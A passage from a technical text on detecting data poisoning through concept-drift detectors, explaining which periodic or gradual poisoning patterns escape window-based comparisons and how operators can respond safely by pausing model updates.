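These attackers did not adapt to the detector. The design also assumes that honest change becomes steadily more common, while poison comes in bursts and stays a small part of the stream. An attacker who increases the poison slowly and never stops would violate this assumption. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that gradual and recurring changes are harder to detect than abrupt ones, even without an attacker.

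Some changes escape a drift detector because of the periods it compares. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, proved which ones. Suppose a detector compares each seven-day period with the seven days before it. An attacker who sends poison only on Saturdays changes the data, but every seven-day period contains the same amount of poison, so the two averages match and no alarm follows. The blind spots depend on the choice of the older period:

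| Older data used for comparison | Changes that escape, even with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| The period just before the current one, of the same length | Any pattern that repeats once per period |
| A fixed early period | A repeating pattern with the same average as the early period |
| Everything so far | Any change in the early data, if later data stay at the early average |

In tests on artificial data, the detectors failed where the theory predicted, with one exception. Blind spots can also be useful, for example when water companies look for leaks through changes in pressure. A detector with one-week periods did not react to the difference between weekdays and weekends and mainly found the leak, while one with one-day periods reacted to weekends.

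Combining detectors helps because a change goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. For example, a pattern missed by both seven-day and ten-day comparisons has to repeat every day. These results ignore random variation, so a change that is detectable in theory can still be too small to notice in practice.

Making drift alarms more sensitive would not show whether a change is malicious. In *Online AutoML*, the number of alarms under poisoning varied widely with the type of classifier, the attack and the amount of poison, so the count is a poor indicator of an attack. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) notes that the correct decision can change while the overall distribution of the data stays the same. A drift detector that monitors only the messages then has no evidence of the change, like the filter in the invoice example.

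An operator can still use a drift alarm safely if it pauses updates instead of starting them. The current model stays in service while reviewers check a sample of the recent data against outside records, such as a call to the supplier, and any new model goes through the reference gate. As with the false-alarm brake, an attacker can set off alarms to delay honest updates, so the operator must also limit how long a pause can last before someone has to decide what to do.
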